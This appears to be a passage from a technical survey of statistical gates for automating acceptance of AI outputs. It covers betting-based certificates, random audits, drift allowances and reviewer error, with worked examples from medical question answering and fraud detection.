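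Khosravi and Huo (2026) build a gate on this idea in *Conformal Selective Acting*. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical language model and updates it every week. A rule-based program checks each answer for errors such as wrong dosages, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail that check. The method keeps a separate wealth for each of 15 thresholds, and the gate uses the most lenient threshold whose wealth is high enough.

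With δ = 5%, testing 15 thresholds raises the required wealth from 20 to 300, and an allowance for restarting the test later raises it to about 493. At the highest stake the method permits, an answer that passes the check multiplies the wealth by 1.026, and an answer that fails halves it. A threshold therefore needs 239 passes to be certified if no answers fail, and each failure adds about 27 to that number. An exact binomial test at a sample size fixed in advance, with a correction for 15 thresholds, would need 112. The betting test needs more because it allows the results to be examined at any time. The formula that Khosravi and Huo give for setting the stake is much more conservative. With no failures so far, it sets the stake at about a tenth of the maximum, and certification would take more than 2,200 passes.

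Drift also means that old successes can hide new failures. After 1,000 passes at the highest stake, it would take 29 failures in a row to bring the wealth back below 493. Khosravi and Huo therefore restart the wealth at preset times when conditions may change. Their guarantee covers every moment of the stream, but it assumes that error rates change little between restarts and never rise as the threshold gets stricter. It also allows some excess over the target, which shrinks as more answers are released.

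They report that theirs was the only one of ten methods compared directly that stayed valid and kept releasing answers in every setting, including five runs in which the model was learning during use. But "valid" is judged by the checking program's verdicts, so if that program is wrong, the certificate is too. And if the verdict is available before an answer goes out, the hospital can more simply withhold every answer that fails. The method is most useful when verdicts arrive later or cost money.

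When verdicts cost money, the company will probably check only a sample. If people check a random 10% of accepted answers, the wealth changes only when an answer is checked, so getting 239 passes takes about 2,390 accepted answers.

Kotte tested a related betting monitor that receives a label for every output, including those sent to people. It never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers, and on easier streams it accepted 65% to 97% of outputs. Few companies could use it, because a company that labels every claim has little need for a gate.

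### Errors that reviewers never see

In normal operation, people label only the claims that the gate declines. Suppose a software update introduces a new kind of false claim, which makes up 50 of every 1,000 claims and always scores near the top. The gate accepts all 50. The reviewers see the same kind of claims as before and find the usual number of errors, so their records don't show that the accepted set has become much worse. Retraining the checker on those records wouldn't help, because they contain no examples of the new mistake.

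Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* Any record of the scores, decisions and labels received so far is compatible with a world in which every claim accepted today is true and with one in which every such claim is false. A rule that uses only the record makes the same decision in both worlds, so it can't guarantee any error rate below 100% in the second. Labels for past claims help only if something links those claims to today's.

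Random audits supply the missing labels. The company selects accepted claims at random with a known probability and asks people to check them. Suppose a gate accepts 6,000 claims in a month, people check a random 5% of them, and 9 of those 300 are false. Each error found represents 20 false claims in the accepted set, so the estimate is 180 false claims, or 3%. The exact binomial upper bound on the false-claim rate at δ = 5% is about 5.2%. If auditors chose the claims that looked most suspicious, the same 9 errors could come from an accepted set with far fewer false claims.

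### Adjusting the threshold from spot checks

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to move the threshold during operation. Their gate sends every claim below the threshold to an expert, and also sends a small random share, γ, of the claims above it. Nothing happens to the threshold when a claim turns out to be true. When the expert finds an error, the threshold changes as follows, where η is a step size:

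- error below the threshold: the threshold falls by ηα
- error in a spot check: the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ

With η = 0.01, a 10% target and spot checks on 5% of claims, the fall is 0.001 and the rise is 0.17. The rise is much larger because each error found in a spot check represents about 19 other unchecked errors. This update moves in the right direction, unlike the one in Kotte's transfer tests.

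The target here is a share of the errors. The method aims to let 10% of all false claims through unchecked and to catch the other 90%. In the running example, the strict threshold misses 12 of 80 false claims, or 15%. Gibbs and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the share that escapes differs from the target by at most:

- (1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of false claims)

The proof assumes that the expert never makes a mistake, but it makes no assumptions about the stream, which may drift or even depend on earlier audits. The numerator in the example is 120, so bringing the gap down to one percentage point takes 12,000 false claims, or 150,000 claims in total at a base false rate of 8%. A larger step would reduce that number in theory, but a single spot check already moves the threshold by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

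Because the bound works in both directions, the method keeps lowering the threshold until about 10% of errors escape, even if an excellent checker could have caught nearly all of them. It also doesn't fix the share of unchecked claims that are false. If 8% of all claims are false, 10% of those escape, and 60% of claims go unchecked, then 1.3% of the unchecked claims are false. If the base rate doubles to 16% and only half of claims go unchecked, that share rises to 3.2%, even though the method still lets through its target of 10% of errors. A company that uses the method should therefore also monitor the base rate of false claims, which it can estimate from the same audits.

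Gibbs and colleagues also give a more complex method whose audit rate approaches the lowest achievable in the long run. In tests on screening harmful requests, annotating text and labelling data, their methods met the error target with substantially less auditing than the alternatives.

### How old the evidence is, and who has to collect it

In fraud detection, the truth about a payment may take weeks to emerge, so even a random audit describes the past. Deng makes the missing connection explicit. Before looking at the audit results, the company declares how fast the error rate could be rising. The gate may then automate a group of payments only if:

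- upper bound from the audits + (declared rate of change × average age of the audits) ≤ α

Suppose the limit is 2%, the audits are four weeks old on average, and the company allows for the error rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. The upper bound from the audits must then be at most 1.6%. For a single test at δ = 5% with no errors found, this raises the number of audits needed from 149 to 186. Once the audits are 20 weeks old on average, the allowance uses up the 2%, and no number of audits is enough.

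The weak point is the declared drift rate, which the audits can't confirm. If the error rate could actually rise by 0.3 points a week, the gate's true error rate could reach 2.8% under a 2% limit. But a company that leaves out the allowance for drift is still assuming that nothing has changed.

Audits also take time from the analysts whose work the gate is meant to reduce. Deng counts reviews and audits in one workload and simulates audits on three historical datasets, two of card payments and one of cryptocurrency transactions. The last column follows from the other two, because every payment the gate doesn't automate needs a review and the rest of the workload is audits.

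| Dataset | Automated | Total review workload | Of which audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 46.0% | 13.4% |
| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 43.1% | 24.4% |

These figures imply that analysts audited about 10%, 20% and 30% of the automated payments. On Elliptic++, more than half of the remaining human work was auditing. Fewer audits would have delayed permission to automate, while more audits would, beyond some point, have increased the total workload. The automation rates also assume no drift (a declared rate of change of zero), so a cautious company that allowed for drift would automate less.

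### An expert checks accepted medical claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) ran an audit of this kind in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared each with passages from the European guidelines. To estimate how many accepted claims were wrong, the researchers sampled 300 and had them rechecked by a second judge, which disputed 11. A hospital doctor then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing any model's verdict.

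| Group | Claims in the sample | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second judge | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |

The doctor found 5 errors in 100 claims, but 5% is not the right estimate, because the disputed claims make up 11% of the reviewed claims and only 3.7% of the sample. Weighting each group by its true size gives:

- (289/300) × 2.2% + (11/300) × 27.3% = 3.2%

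The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. Masimov and colleagues write that the unweighted figure of 5% would overstate the error rate about threefold, but it is only about 1.6 times the estimated rate of 3.2%.

This is too little evidence to certify a strict target. For the undisputed claims alone, with 2 errors among 89, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate is 6.9% at δ = 5%. The claims also aren't independent. Two of the five errors are the same mistake in different answers, which both give a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

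The second judge helps identify which claims most need extra review, since a disputed claim was about twelve times as likely to be wrong as an undisputed one. Masimov and colleagues suggest that combining the two models would intercept four of the five errors, because the judge disputed three and called a fourth unverifiable. But the same weighting applies to this count, since each error found among the undisputed claims represents more than three in the sample. The 300 claims contain an estimated 9.5 errors, of which the judge disputed only three. Reviewing the disputed claims would therefore remove about a third of the errors with very little work, but only random audits can reveal the rest.

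All the errors were small departures from the guideline, such as a shifted threshold or a recommendation stated too strongly, and none was an invention. But only one doctor judged the answers, and the second judge was the model that had written them, so it may have missed its own errors.

### The error of the whole workflow

A certificate for the accepted set leaves out what happens to the other claims. Let J be the joint false-accept rate and μ the base false rate. Suppose reviewers miss a share m of the false claims they receive and wrongly change a share s of the true ones. The share of all claims that are wrong at the end is then:

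- J + m × (false claims sent to review) + s × (true claims sent to review)

False claims sent to review make up a share μ − J of all claims. The next table applies this to the running example for careful reviewers, who miss 10% of false claims and spoil 1% of true ones, and hurried reviewers, who miss 20% and spoil 2%.

| Rule | Reviewed per 1,000 | Final error, careful reviewers | Final error, hurried reviewers |
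|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Loose threshold | 200 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Strict threshold | 400 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 1.7% | 3.4% |

More review always reduces errors when reviewers are careful, but when they are hurried, reviewing everything leads to more errors than using the strict threshold. This is because hurried reviewers reject more true claims than false ones among the claims the gate would have accepted.

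Limited review capacity can make the looser threshold the better choice. Suppose the company's staff can check 200 claims carefully but have to hurry if 400 arrive. The loose threshold then gives a final error rate of 2.6%, while the strict one gives 3.2% despite having the better certificate.

The medical study shows how large s can be when the reviewer is another program. GPT-5.4 rewrote each claim the verifier objected to. In 15 of the 75 groups of claims that the verifier had objected to by mistake, the rewriting left a new error. Such rewrites caused 17 of the 49 real errors that Masimov and colleagues found among the claims still flagged in the final answers.

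Lonkar adds costs to the calculation. If a wrong claim costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewed claim still has a chance r of being wrong, then review is worth its cost only when the probability that the claim is true is below:

- 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs 20 rupees and leaves 1% of fields wrong. For an account number, where a mistake costs 5,000 rupees, a person should review anything less than 98.6% certain. For a delivery note, where a mistake costs 100 rupees, the threshold is 79%. If a mistake costs no more than the review, the field should be accepted without review. This rule needs the probability that each individual claim is correct, but a certificate gives only an average over the accepted set.

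Reviewers' mistakes also distort the audits. If 3% of accepted claims are false and reviewers miss a fifth of them, the measured error rate will be about 2.4%, however many claims they check. Lonkar recommends measuring how often reviewers approve machine errors and how often they change correct output. A company can do this by mixing claims with known answers into the queue.

Lonkar's full procedure considers only thresholds that keep the upper bounds on critical errors within their limits and the number of reviews within capacity. Among these, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost of remaining errors and review. If no threshold meets both constraints, the system doesn't qualify for automatic acceptance, and the company may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.
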